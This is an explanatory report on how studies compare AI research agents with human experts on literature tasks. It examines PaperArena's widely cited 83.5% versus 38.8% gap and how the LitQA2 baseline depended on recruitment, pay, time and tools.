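# Comparing AI agents with human experts on questions about the research literature

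## What is being compared, and why the results seem to conflict

Researchers spend much of their time finding papers on a topic, searching a paper for a particular value, comparing what several groups found, and summarizing the state of a field. Developers now build AI systems to do the same work, and a growing number of studies compare these systems with people trained in the field. The experts score twice as high as the best system in some studies, but the system matches or beats them in others.

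A literature task here is one that requires finding an answer in published research or piecing one together from it. Most of the systems tested are agents, which are language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that plan, call tools and act over several steps to finish a task. Given a question about a paper, an agent might search the web, open a PDF, take two numbers from a table and run code to calculate a percentage before answering.

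A language model only produces text. Other software, called the harness, passes the model's requests to the search engine or code interpreter, feeds the results back, and ends the run after a set number of steps. The harness includes the tools, prompts, step limits and memory. A common simple harness, ReAct, has the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls until it gives an answer. More elaborate harnesses split the job among several copies of a model, or add search tools built for scientific papers. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

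### Four kinds of literature task

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring them. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,400 problems from across the research process, including good examples of the four kinds of literature task.

The simplest task to state is finding papers. In one problem, the agent must find research on a clustering-based way to make attention more efficient in Transformers, the design behind today's language models. It may submit up to 250 papers, most relevant first, each with a verbatim snippet that supports its relevance. An agent can do badly by missing relevant papers or by mixing them with many irrelevant ones.

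Another kind of task is answering a question from a paper's full text. One biology question is by what factor active smell-receptor genes in mice increase their contacts with "Greek islands", stretches of DNA that help regulate those genes. The choices are 1.7, 2.0, 2.7, 3.0 and 27-fold, plus "insufficient information". Few people would know the number offhand, so answering requires finding the right paper and then the right passage in it.

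Combining several papers is harder to do by lookup. In the AstaBench example, the agent receives nine papers about wireless receivers that draw both information and power from the same radio signal. It must build a table with one row per paper and five columns, which it chooses itself, comparing how the receivers operate. A column is useful only if it fits all nine papers, so reading them one at a time is not enough.

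The last kind is writing a synthesis, a report that combines findings from the literature. One question is whether dropout has any effects, good or bad, beyond keeping a neural network from merely memorising its training examples. Dropout does this by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The agent must write a report in sections, with a citation for each claim and quoted snippets from the sources.

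Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. Among the agents that Bragg and colleagues tested, all running on models from 2025 or earlier, the best scores were about 85% on written reports and about 43% on tables. This gap shows why "agents can do literature work" is too broad a claim to test, though it doesn't show that tables are twice as hard, because the scoring rules differ.

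### Answer keys, judges and human baselines

Markers grade people and agents against the same set of reference answers, called the answer key. For the mouse question, the key is a single letter, which a few lines of code can check. A written report needs a looser key. Bragg and colleagues use a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer covers. Their sample rubric, for a question about how AI hallucination (confident false output) relates to AI bias, has five essential points carrying one seventh of the weight each and four useful extras carrying one fourteenth each. An answer that fully covered the essential points but none of the extras would earn 5/7 of the coverage mark, or about 71%.

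A language model gives each point a score of 0, 1 or 2. A language model that marks answers, either as right or wrong or point by point as here, is called a model judge. Researchers use model judges because human markers are slow and expensive, and because exact matching by code fails when correct answers differ in wording.

Answer keys can also be made in odd ways. Bragg and colleagues created their rubrics by having a language model extract the important points from AI-written reports and merge the ones that overlapped. These rubrics reflect what a typical answer contains reasonably well, but an expert could lose marks for a correct but unusual answer.

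The human baseline is the measured score of a defined group of people on the same benchmark, under stated conditions. The group needs to be defined because "expert" can mean a PhD candidate, someone with a PhD, or a specialist in the question's exact subfield, depending on the study. The conditions include how long people had and which tools, AI or otherwise, they could use.

Many studies that seem to compare agents with experts actually compare them with an answer key that experts wrote, and include no human baseline. For example, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) checks agents' conclusions against published systematic reviews, and states that its reported upper bound is not an independent human baseline. A second team of experts, given the same question in the same week, would not reproduce the first team's review exactly either. Without testing such a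 team, nobody knows how far below 100% it would score.

### The measures

Five measures recur in these studies, and two of them often go by the bare name "precision":

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by all questions.
- Answer precision is the number of correct answers divided by the questions answered, leaving out those declined.
- Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search found.
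- Search precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant.
- The gap is the human baseline minus the agent's score, in percentage points.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a group of experts with PhDs answers every question and gets 70 right. An agent answers 80, declines the other 20, and gets 60 right. The test also includes a search problem for which 40 relevant papers exist. The experts submit 16 papers, of which 14 are relevant, and the agent submits 50, of which 20 are relevant.

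| Measure | Experts | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70/100 = 70% | 60/100 = 60% | 10 points |
| Answer precision | 70/100 = 70% | 60/80 = 75% | −5 points |
| Recall | 14/40 = 35% | 20/40 = 50% | −15 points |
| Search precision | 14/16 = 87.5% | 20/50 = 40% | 47.5 points |

The experts score higher on two rows and the agent on the other two, even though every row scores the same answers. Which row matters depends on the use. Someone checking a drug dose would rather have no answer than a wrong one, so they care about answer precision. Recall comes first for someone starting a systematic review, because they would rather sift out irrelevant studies than miss a relevant one.

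The gap is also different from the ratio. You could describe 40% as "half as good" as 80%, and 10% as "half as good" as 20%, but the first gap is 40 points and the second is 10.

### Two findings from 2026

Two claims from 2026 show the conflict most clearly. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of AI, put the best agents at "roughly half of what PhD experts achieve" on end-to-end research tasks, based mainly on PaperArena, a benchmark of questions about AI papers. But in February, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had published a paper in *Nature* on OpenScholar, a system that answers research questions with citations. According to the University of Washington (2026), 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of subject experts 51% of the time, and 70% of the time when the system used the larger model GPT-4o.

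Both claims can be true because the two results come from different measures, people and models. The PaperArena figure of 38.8% is the share of answers that a judge marked correct. The OpenScholar figure of 51% is a share of votes in comparisons between two pieces of writing, and it amounts to a tie. A person can prefer the fuller of two answers without having checked every fact in either. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PaperArena*, had three PhD candidates answer questions, while in the OpenScholar study some experts wrote answers and others judged them. Neither result settles how agents compare with experts in general.

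The measured gap between agents and experts depends on the people, the questions, the conditions, the scoring and the version of the model. Changing just one of these can change the result a lot. When Bragg and colleagues replaced OpenAI's o3 with the newer GPT-5 in a plain ReAct harness, the score on one biology search task rose by 25.3 points, so a gap measured on that task with o3 would have needed revising within months. On most other benchmarks the gain was 5 points or less, and several specialised agents did worse with the newer model.

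Results also depend on which papers an agent can read in full. Bragg and colleagues' own search agent reached 93.3% recall on 75 biology questions for which its index held the full text of every paper. Recall was 70.3% on the complete set of 199 questions, where the index held only abstracts for more than half. Differences between the questions may explain some of the drop, but a reader who saw only the lower figure could easily blame the model when the index lacked the full text.

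The time limit can change whether agents or experts do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, describes tests on AI research tasks in which agents did better than human experts when time was short and worse when it was long. It also describes a comparison in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried the ideas out. Neither was a literature task, but giving experts ten minutes per question, or scoring a plan instead of the finished work, could likewise decide the result of a literature study.

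### What agents can do in late 2026

Both 2026 findings were based on models that were already old when the claims became news. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the best PaperArena score came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in mid-2025. By November 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models in November on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. They found that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. This is only indirect evidence about models' ability to read papers.

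Results on office research work are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it expects of human work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that neither of those newer models, nor any of the four others Epoch tested, met the standard it sets for its employees.

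In mid-2026, direct tests on the literature showed large errors. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the best of seven search agents missed about half of the 19 papers experts had listed on how a heart-muscle protein binds calcium. The best overall score in *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers and integrating their contents, was 49.39%. In the health study, 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions systems wrote contradicted the expert review on at least one fact, depending on the system.

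These tests came out between June and August, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and some of the agents tested were older still. The health study included OpenAI research agents built on o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025. The study's error rates are good evidence about those agents but much weaker evidence about what a researcher would get from the best agent in December 2026.

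## A much-cited gap: PaperArena's 83.5% against 38.8%

The claim that the best agents do about half as well as PhD experts is based on a single row of a table in PaperArena, which Wang and colleagues first posted on 13 October 2025. Three PhD candidates answered 83.5% of a set of questions about AI papers correctly, and the best agent answered 38.78% correctly, a gap of 44.7 points. But the candidates answered only about a quarter of the questions the agents answered, and they had help from an AI model. The paper gives enough detail to check how much these differences matter.

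### The questions

Wang and colleagues started with 14,435 open-access AI papers, all from 2025 so that the models were less likely to have been trained on them. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each paper with 20 yes-or-no features covering its influence, field, method and type of evaluation. An algorithm then grouped similar papers into clusters and picked 50 from the clusters' centres. It added another 50 one at a time, each time taking the paper that differed most from those already chosen.

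The resulting 100 papers cover a wide range of topics, but they aren't a random sample, because half were chosen for being unusual. The scores of 83.5% and 38.78% therefore don't estimate how well people or agents would do on a typical AI paper.

Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the questions. Five people the paper calls PhD experts removed the trivial and unanswerable ones, then rewrote the rest to sound like something a researcher would ask and cut phrases that revealed where to look. This left 784 questions. Three other experts rated a random sample of them, and their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests the raters applied much the same standard, but some questions may not have met it.

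The drafting instructions asked for questions that nobody could answer from the starting paper alone, each needing between 4 and 10 tool calls. One of the templates begins with a paper whose table lists a score of 65.4 for Llama 2, an older language model from Meta. The question is whether that matches the score in the original Llama 2 paper, and if not, by how much it differs. An agent would have to:

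1. open the first paper's PDF,
2. read the score from the table,
3. work out which paper the citation refers to,
4. open that paper,
5. find the score on exactly the same data, and
6. run code to calculate the difference.

A sequence of tool calls like this is called a tool chain. A mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong, so longer chains are harder to complete correctly. If an agent got each of the six steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power).

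For these steps, the agents had eight tools to parse PDFs, search long texts for relevant passages, read tables, read figures, look up citations, search the web, query a database of conference papers and run Python code.

Of the questions, 126 are multiple-choice, 373 need a concise answer such as a number or a name, and 285 need an open answer with some explanation. The people who rewrote the questions also labelled 167 as easy, 368 as medium and 249 as hard. These labels describe the work involved, from looking up a single fact (easy) to combining sources, following references or running code (hard). They don't depend on how many people or models got the question wrong.

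### What the agents scored

Wang and colleagues tested nine models in two harnesses. In the single-agent harness, one model did everything. In the multi-agent harness, a manager agent made the plan and handed parts of it to other agents. The dates below come from the version labels in the paper.

| Model | Version | Single agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.10% | 38.78% |
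| o4-mini-high | April 2025 | 33.93% | 37.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 34.18% | 36.73% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 30.61% | 34.57% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 29.97% | 34.31% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 27.17% | 30.74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 24.62% | 29.34% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | July 2025 | 23.47% | 28.83% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 22.32% | 26.28% |

The multi-agent harness helped every model, by between 2.5 and 5.4 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that meant 304 correct answers instead of 283.

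It scored much lower on hard questions, answering 46 of 249 correctly (18.47%). That leaves 258 correct answers on the 535 easy and medium questions, or about 48%.

Each agent could take at most 40 steps per question and had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. The step limit probably ended few runs, since in the multi-agent harness Kimi K2 averaged about 12 tool calls per question and Qwen3-235B-Instruct about 8. The token limit may have mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out long reasoning before it acts, and if that reasoning counted towards the limit, the limit may have cut off some of its answers.

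The agents could also have scored higher with a bigger budget. When Wang and colleagues ran each question several times and took the most common answer, every model they tried this on improved. Each extra run cost about as much as the first, but the first few helped the most. Giving an agent the correct tool chain in advance also helped. So 38.78% is the best model's score in an ordinary run, not the highest score it could have reached.

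The paper also breaks the single-agent scores down by ability. Of the five models shown, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at web browsing (40.61%) and at reading figures and tables (40.03%), while Claude Sonnet 4 did best on questions that required code (41.12%). These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. Each of the 784 questions belongs to one ability, so a model's four ability scores, weighted by the number of questions, should average to its overall score. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking they average 23.4%, but its overall score is 29.97%. The breakdown may still rank the models correctly, but it is less reliable than the main table for exact claims.

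### What the three candidates did

The three computer science PhD candidates had 16 hours over two days to finish a 200-question subset called PaperArena-Human. They could search the web, use Python for calculations and use GPT-4o for help understanding documents.

The 83.5% is therefore the score of people working with an AI assistant. GPT-4o wasn't one of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested as agents, so we can't tell how much of the score it could have achieved by itself.

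The time candidates had per question depends on how they divided the work. If each candidate answered all 200 questions in the sixteen hours, they had 4.8 minutes per question, which is very little time to follow a citation into a second paper, find the right table and calculate a difference. If they split the questions between them, each had about 67 to answer and 14.4 minutes per question.

The paper's results table offers a clue about which it was. It gives the candidates' accuracy for each combination of format and difficulty, and another table gives the number of questions in each combination. Multiplying the two recovers the number of correct answers:

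| Format | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 7 of 8 | 16 of 19 | 5 of 7 | 28 of 34 |
| Concise answer | 22 of 24 | 41 of 48 | 15 of 22 | 78 of 94 |
| Open answer | 7 of 8 | 26 of 30 | 28 of 34 | 61 of 72 |
| All | 36 of 40 | 83 of 97 | 48 of 63 | 167 of 200 |

All nine percentages correspond to a whole number of questions, and the total of 167 out of 200 is exactly 83.5%. This suggests that each question had one marked answer. If all three candidates had answered every question and the paper had averaged their marks, a group of 8 questions would have had 24 marks, and its percentage could have been any multiple of 1/24. Only a third of the possible totals in each group would correspond to a whole number of questions, so the chance of this happening in all nine groups is about 1 in 20,000 (one third to the ninth power).

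The candidates may have produced one answer per question by dividing the questions among themselves, or by all answering and then settling on a joint answer, for example by majority vote. The difference matters because a panel usually does better than its individual members. If three people are each right 74% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 83.5% of the time. The baseline would then be a team score, and a typical member would have scored nearly 10 points lower.

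With only 200 questions, chance also affects the score. The 95% Wilson interval for 167 correct out of 200 runs from about 78% to 88%. This interval treats the answers as independent draws from one pool, so it ignores differences between the three people, which could be large.

Suppose the three candidates split the questions between them and got 60 of 67, 57 of 67 and 50 of 66 right. The total is still 167, but the individual scores are 90%, 85% and 76%. An interval for the average PhD candidate, calculated from those three scores, would run from about 66% to 100%. The paper doesn't report each candidate's score, so the real interval could be narrower or wider than this.

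### Does the gap survive a closer look?

Even 66% is far above 38.78%, so the gap is unlikely to be due only to the small number of people tested, but its size is uncertain. If PhD candidates in general scored 70%, for instance, the gap would be 31 points instead of 45, and agents would score more than half as high as people.

By the paper's own labels, the candidates did not get an easier mix of questions, which might otherwise have explained the gap. Of their 200 questions, 31.5% were hard, compared with 31.8% of the full benchmark. A more exact check is to apply the candidates' accuracy in each of the nine groups to the number of questions the full benchmark has in that group. For example, they got 28 of 34 hard open questions right, which would be about 115 of the 140 in the full set. The total for all nine groups is 656 of 784, or 83.7%, which is almost the same as the 83.5% they scored.

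This calculation would not detect a subset whose hard questions were easier than the other hard questions, and likewise for the other groups. Another part of the paper provides a rough check on that.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, marking one as right if its conclusion was accurate and supported by valid reasoning, regardless of style. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human markers on PaperArena-Human. The marks agreed for 98.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 98.0% of the candidates' answers.

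They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two markers each passed a random 39% of an agent's answers, they would agree about 52.5% of the time. With an observed agreement of 98.5%, kappa would be (0.985 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or 0.97, which is the value PaperArena gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kappa was lower for the candidates, at 0.93, mainly because most of their answers were right, so two markers would agree more often by chance.

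The formula also limits what Gemini 2.5 Pro could have scored on the answers in this check. Chance agreement is lowest when half the answers are right, and rises as the share of right answers approaches 0% or 100%. With 98.5% agreement, kappa comes to 0.97 only if the share of right answers is between about 31% and 69%. Even 69% is 14 points below the candidates' score. The candidates' questions may have been somewhat easier than the rest, but that can't account for the whole gap.

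Marking errors can't account for the gap either. The judge and the human markers disagreed on about 4 of the candidates' 200 answers, which could move the score by 2 points at most. But comparing their marks might not reveal a wrong answer in the key, because both could have marked against it and agreed.

The gap also widens as the questions get harder. The candidates led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 39 points on the easy and medium questions together (87% to 48%) and by 58 points on the hard ones (76% to 18%). The human figure for hard questions is based on only 63 answers, with an interval from 64% to 85%, but the agent's score is well below that range.

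The candidates got 85% of the open questions right and 82% of the multiple-choice ones, even though guessing could help with multiple choice. With samples this small, the 3-point difference could easily be chance. The paper reports that the agents were less accurate on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

PaperArena is good evidence of a large gap between the three people it tested, with their tools and GPT-4o, and the nine models it tested in two harnesses. It is much weaker evidence that agents score about half as well as people, because the human baseline could move by 10 points or more with different people, and the agents' score rose when they got more attempts.

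### From the paper to the headlines

Some of the detail disappeared before anyone else wrote about the study. PaperArena describes its participants as "computer science Ph.D. candidates", but its results table labels them "Ph.D. Experts", and its project page calls 83.50% the "Ph.D. expert baseline". PhD candidates in computer science can reasonably count as experts on AI papers, but someone who sees only the label will probably picture more than three people, all of whom already have doctorates.

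Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, then used the label. Its science chapter lists the "roughly half" claim as a highlight, with the 38.8% and 83.5% as evidence. The highlight omits the number of people, the 200-question subset, the time limit and the help from GPT-4o.

The description of the task changed too. Wang and colleagues referred in their conclusion to "end-to-end scientific reasoning", by which they meant using tools to work through a question from start to finish. The highlight refers to "end-to-end scientific research tasks", which usually means choosing a problem, designing and running a study, analysing the data and writing up the results. No PaperArena question requires an agent to do all of this. The hardest ones involve combining papers, tracing references or recalculating a published number.

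Almost 20 pages after the highlight, in the same chapter, Stanford HAI accurately describes the benchmark as a test of answering questions by "stitching together evidence across multiple papers". Its web summary of the chapter repeats the highlight, with a chart of the scores, but omits this description.

The chapter also makes the evidence look broader than it is. It introduces PaperArena and AstaBench as two "cross-domain" benchmarks on which even the best agents fall well below experts. But all of PaperArena's papers are about AI, and Wang and colleagues list other sciences as future work. For AstaBench, the chapter reports the agents' scores and costs but no expert score. The highlight adds that frontier models reach about 17% on BixBench, a bioinformatics analysis benchmark, but it gives no expert score there either. The comparison with experts therefore depends entirely on the 200 answers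 from the three candidates.

The comparison varies across the other results in this chapter, so "roughly half" is not a general measure of how AI performs against experts in science. On PHYBench, a set of 500 original physics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9%, close to its 38.8% on PaperArena, but human experts scored 61.9%, so the model did about 60% as well as they did. On ChemBench, which has more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models did better than human chemists on average. Neither benchmark is a literature task.

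The trade publication R&D World reported PaperArena's results in a single sentence, as 38.8% for "the top multi-agent setup" against 83.5% for PhD experts. The sentence before it is about ReplicationBench, where systems try to replicate whole astrophysics papers and the best score below 20%. The two benchmarks measure different things, although putting their results side by side makes them look comparable. Replicating a paper means redoing its analysis, while most PaperArena questions are about what papers already contain.

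The AI Index's chart names all nine models but gives no release dates, and its source line dates the paper to 2026. When the report called them "the best AI agents", the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that ranked first was already about ten months old.

By the AI Index's own account, agents can improve a lot in ten months. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the same edition, reported that agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line tasks, had risen from 20% in 2025 to 77.3%. On cybersecurity problems, it had risen from 15% in 2024 to 93%. Progress on those tasks may not carry over to questions about papers, so PaperArena scores could have risen by much less.

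## Recruiting, paying and equipping the human experts

The score of PaperArena's three candidates depended partly on the rules they worked under. Whoever runs a comparison decides what training the experts need, how many to recruit, what to pay them and how much time to give them. They also decide whether the experts may read paywalled papers, use AI or decline a question. A 2024 study of biology questions describes most of these decisions in detail.

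### Nine biologists and 248 questions

FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, built PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers, summarises the passages that look relevant and writes an answer with citations. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared it with nine people on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers. The question writers looked for facts that appear in a paper's main text but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Every question offered the option "insufficient information", which counted as declining to answer except on a few unanswerable questions, where it was correct.

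The nine evaluators had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. They had up to a week to complete each 20-question quiz, and could search the internet and read journals through their institutions. Skarlinski and colleagues asked them not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT, but had no way to enforce this. The evaluators gave 266 answers in total, so nearly every question got a single human answer.

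Evaluators earned a base of $3 to $6 per question, plus a bonus for each correct answer. The bonus equalled the base for those who scored 80% or more overall, half the base for those between 60% and 80%, and $1 for those below 60%. At a base of $6, someone with 15 right out of 20 earned $165 and someone with 16 right earned $216, so evaluators near the 80% threshold had good reason to keep looking. Some evaluators also got $150 for finishing a quiz.

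The people and the agent had almost the same accuracy, but the agent's answer precision was 11 points higher. Dividing accuracy by answer precision gives the share of questions answered, about 92% for the people. Skarlinski and colleagues report that the agent declined to answer 21.9% of the questions. The table shows the results per 100 questions, rounded to whole questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Answer precision |
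|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine evaluators | 68 | 24 | 8 | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 | 66.0% | 85.2% |

Skarlinski and colleagues called the agent's precision superhuman (p = 0.0036) and found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.66). The study had only nine people, and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in accuracy.

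### How declining questions raised the agent's precision

The agent answered slightly fewer questions correctly than the human experts did, but its precision was higher because it gave half as many wrong answers. It also declined to answer 14 more questions out of every 100.

Suppose the evaluators guessed on 14 of their answers, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. About 3 of those guesses would be right and 11 wrong. If they had declined those questions instead, they would have had 65 right, 13 wrong and 22 declined. Their accuracy would have dropped by less than 3 points, but their answer precision would have risen to 83% (65/78), almost the same as the agent's. The study doesn't report how often people guessed, so this only shows that a modest amount of guessing could explain most of the difference in precision.

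The evaluators had a good reason to guess, because the bonus rewarded correct answers and there was no deduction for wrong ones. The agent, however, had instructions to reply "I cannot answer" if the passages it had found were insufficient. FutureHouse could also trade accuracy against precision by changing how many summarised passages the agent used for its final answer. Accuracy was highest with 5 passages and precision with 15.

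Still, declining questions only helps if a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper about a literature-search tool from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, includes scores for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four other sets of biology tasks. The model answered 57% of the questions and human experts answered 88%, yet the model's precision was lower, at 60% compared with 83%. PaperQA2 was much better at choosing which questions to decline, which would benefit a researcher who needs a reliable answer.

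The size of the agent's advantage is less certain, because FutureHouse used LitQA2 to guide the agent's design. FutureHouse wrote the last 101 questions after doing most of the engineering. With three different models inside the agent, accuracy on these new questions stayed within 5 points of accuracy on the older 147. Answer precision fell from 91–94% on the older questions to 82–83% on the new ones, which narrowed the agent's lead over the evaluators' 73.8% to 8 or 9 points.

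### What an expert outside their subfield represents

Skarlinski and colleagues write in the abstract of the LitQA2 paper that PaperQA2 "matches or exceeds subject matter expert performance". But they describe handing out quizzes and don't mention matching questions to each person's specialism. Someone who studies plant roots, for example, would not be a subject-matter expert on most questions about mouse smell receptors.

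Such a person can understand the right paper once they have it, but they lack a specialist's knowledge of which groups work on the topic, which terms those groups use and which papers they have published. Their score is a reasonable baseline for a researcher looking something up in a neighbouring field, where many people would want an agent's help. It is much less useful for judging how an agent compares with a specialist in the topic, who might remember the paper.

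Specialists would probably score higher, but it is hard to guess by how much. LitQA2 questions are about obscure intermediate findings, which even a specialist may have to look up. Measuring the difference would require giving the same people questions from inside and outside their subfields.

Some baselines match the questions to each expert. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, includes a test of troubleshooting in molecular biology. Expert biologists each answered only the questions relevant to their expertise, and their median score was 33%. The four models tested scored between 32.7% and 47.4%. Matching should help people, but it doesn't guarantee a high score on a hard test. It also means that each expert answers a different set of questions, while the models have to answer them all.

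*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Such a sample makes sense for measuring general abilities. On a question from a biology paper, though, the comparison would mostly reflect how few adults have studied biology, and a laboratory would learn little from knowing that an agent had beaten them.

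### How many people, and whose answer counts

Recruiting more people makes the human score depend less on who happened to sign up, without biasing it up or down. The nine LitQA2 evaluators' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so a score of 56% or 80% from one evaluator would have been unremarkable.

Some of that spread comes from luck with the questions. A person with a long-run accuracy of 67.7% who answers 30 questions will typically score about 8.5 points above or below that by chance. Without this luck, the spread between people would be about 8 points (the square root of 11.9² − 8.5²). Randomly recruiting another nine similar people would typically shift the average by about 4 points, and with groups of three the shift would be about 7.

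The agent's standard deviation in accuracy is much smaller, at 1.2 points, but it measures the variation between three runs of one agent on the same 248 questions. This is like having one evaluator take the same quiz three times, rather than having different evaluators take it.

Team scores are usually higher than individual ones, and PaperArena's may be a team score. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether models can spot missing details that would stop someone from implementing a research idea. For its human baseline, researchers with machine learning experience judged 100 examples, and a further adjudication step settled the answers to be scored. On whether an idea was ready to implement, the adjudicated answers scored 91% for real examples and 95% for synthetic ones. An agent that scored just under 91% on the real examples might therefore still do better than most of the individual researchers.

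### Pay

Paying extra for correct answers should make people try harder, and it had a small effect on scores in the best direct measurement here. *ChatBench* (2025) studied online crowd workers who answered questions alone and then with a chatbot. One pilot with 100 participants paid nothing extra for correct answers, and another paid a bonus. Accuracy was 3 points higher in the pilot with the bonus, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer.

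These were two separate pilots, so other differences between them may have contributed. The result also may not apply to experts searching the literature. Trying harder helps only a little when someone either knows the answer or doesn't, but on LitQA2 another half hour of searching could turn up the right paper. The LitQA2 study had no group without bonuses, so it can't show how much the bonuses helped.

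How experts are paid may matter more than how much they are paid. A bonus for each correct answer encourages guessing, a flat hourly rate gives experts little reason to hurry, and a flat fee per question rewards those who finish fastest.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, recommends giving human participants strong incentives, enough time and suitable tools. It warns that poorly motivated or poorly equipped participants can make the baseline artificially low. A low baseline would overstate a model's danger in a safety test and a new agent's ability in the paper that introduces it.

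### Time allowed and time spent

More time raises human scores on literature tasks because people can read another paper or try another search. But the time they actually spend can be very different from the time they are allowed.

The LitQA2 paper says its experts had no time limit, and a week for 20 questions comes close to that. By the evaluators' own estimates, though, they earned an average of $50 to $100 an hour. At that rate, someone who earned $165 for a quiz would have spent 1.7 to 3.3 hours on it, or 5 to 10 minutes per question. Including the $150 completion payment raises this to 9 to 19 minutes. The 67.7% score therefore probably reflects only minutes of work per question. For this reason, STREAM (ChemBio) asks developers to report both the time allowed and the time people typically spent on a question.

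A strict time limit can have a large effect. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested web searching in Korean. Its questions cover subjects such as pop songs, transport and school exams rather than research literature, but they need the same kind of patient searching. Four native Korean speakers attempted 60 questions between them, with 30 minutes per question, a search engine and no AI. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and ran out of time on the other 44. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 that could make up to 10 searches per question, got 26 right and 24 wrong, and gave no answer to 10.

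The model was far more accurate, with 43% to the people's 15%, but the people had slightly higher answer precision, with 9 of 16 answers correct (56%) against the model's 26 of 50 (52%). That lead could easily be chance, since it is based on only 16 answers. The two measures disagree because the people left 44 of the 60 questions unanswered. PaperQA2, by contrast, left questions unanswered more often than the people it was compared with. Longer time limits would have turned some of the 44 blanks into right answers and others into wrong ones, but we can't tell from the test how many of each.

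*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) instead required annotators to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Using only web search, they attempted some of the questions in BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 web-search questions designed to take people a long time. They solved 30%, while the eleven models tested scored between 51% and 77%.

The two-hour rule makes it hard to blame the low human score on lack of effort. But these annotators weren't experts on the subject of each question, and the question writers had set out to make the answers hard to find. Their 30% score is a baseline for persistent searching by people who start with little knowledge of the topic, so it can't replace a score for biologists answering questions about biology papers.

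### Search engines, paywalls and memory

Better tools also raise experts' scores, sometimes because they can find leaked questions. Skarlinski and colleagues ran a third round of quizzes after the two behind the published LitQA2 result. Several evaluators scored above 90% on sets of questions where earlier evaluators had averaged 66.3%. Some of the questions, which FutureHouse had posted on GitHub, had spread to other websites, where a Google search could find them. The researchers excluded the third-round answers to the 147 older questions. PaperQA2 didn't use Google, so the leak didn't affect its score.

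If nobody had noticed, the human baseline would have risen and the agent would have looked worse. Allowing "any online tool" is fair only while the answers aren't online, and they could be posted between rounds of testing.

Access to paywalled papers is a less visible advantage. The LitQA2 evaluators could read whatever their institutions subscribed to, while PaperQA2 could read only papers in FutureHouse's own collection or available through open links. When the European laboratory's researchers later tested their search tool on LitQA2, they kept only the 91 of the 248 questions whose source paper was available in full in Europe PMC, a free database of life-science research. An equally skilled biologist without a university login might find other copies of some papers but would probably score well below the nine evaluators.

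Agents can also draw on what they memorised during training, which a list of permitted tools doesn't show. In the LiveBrowseComp study, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without any search tool. The study therefore added 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days. People found these about as hard as the originals, solving 31%. The models' scores dropped to between 28% and 43% with tools, and to below 2% without them.

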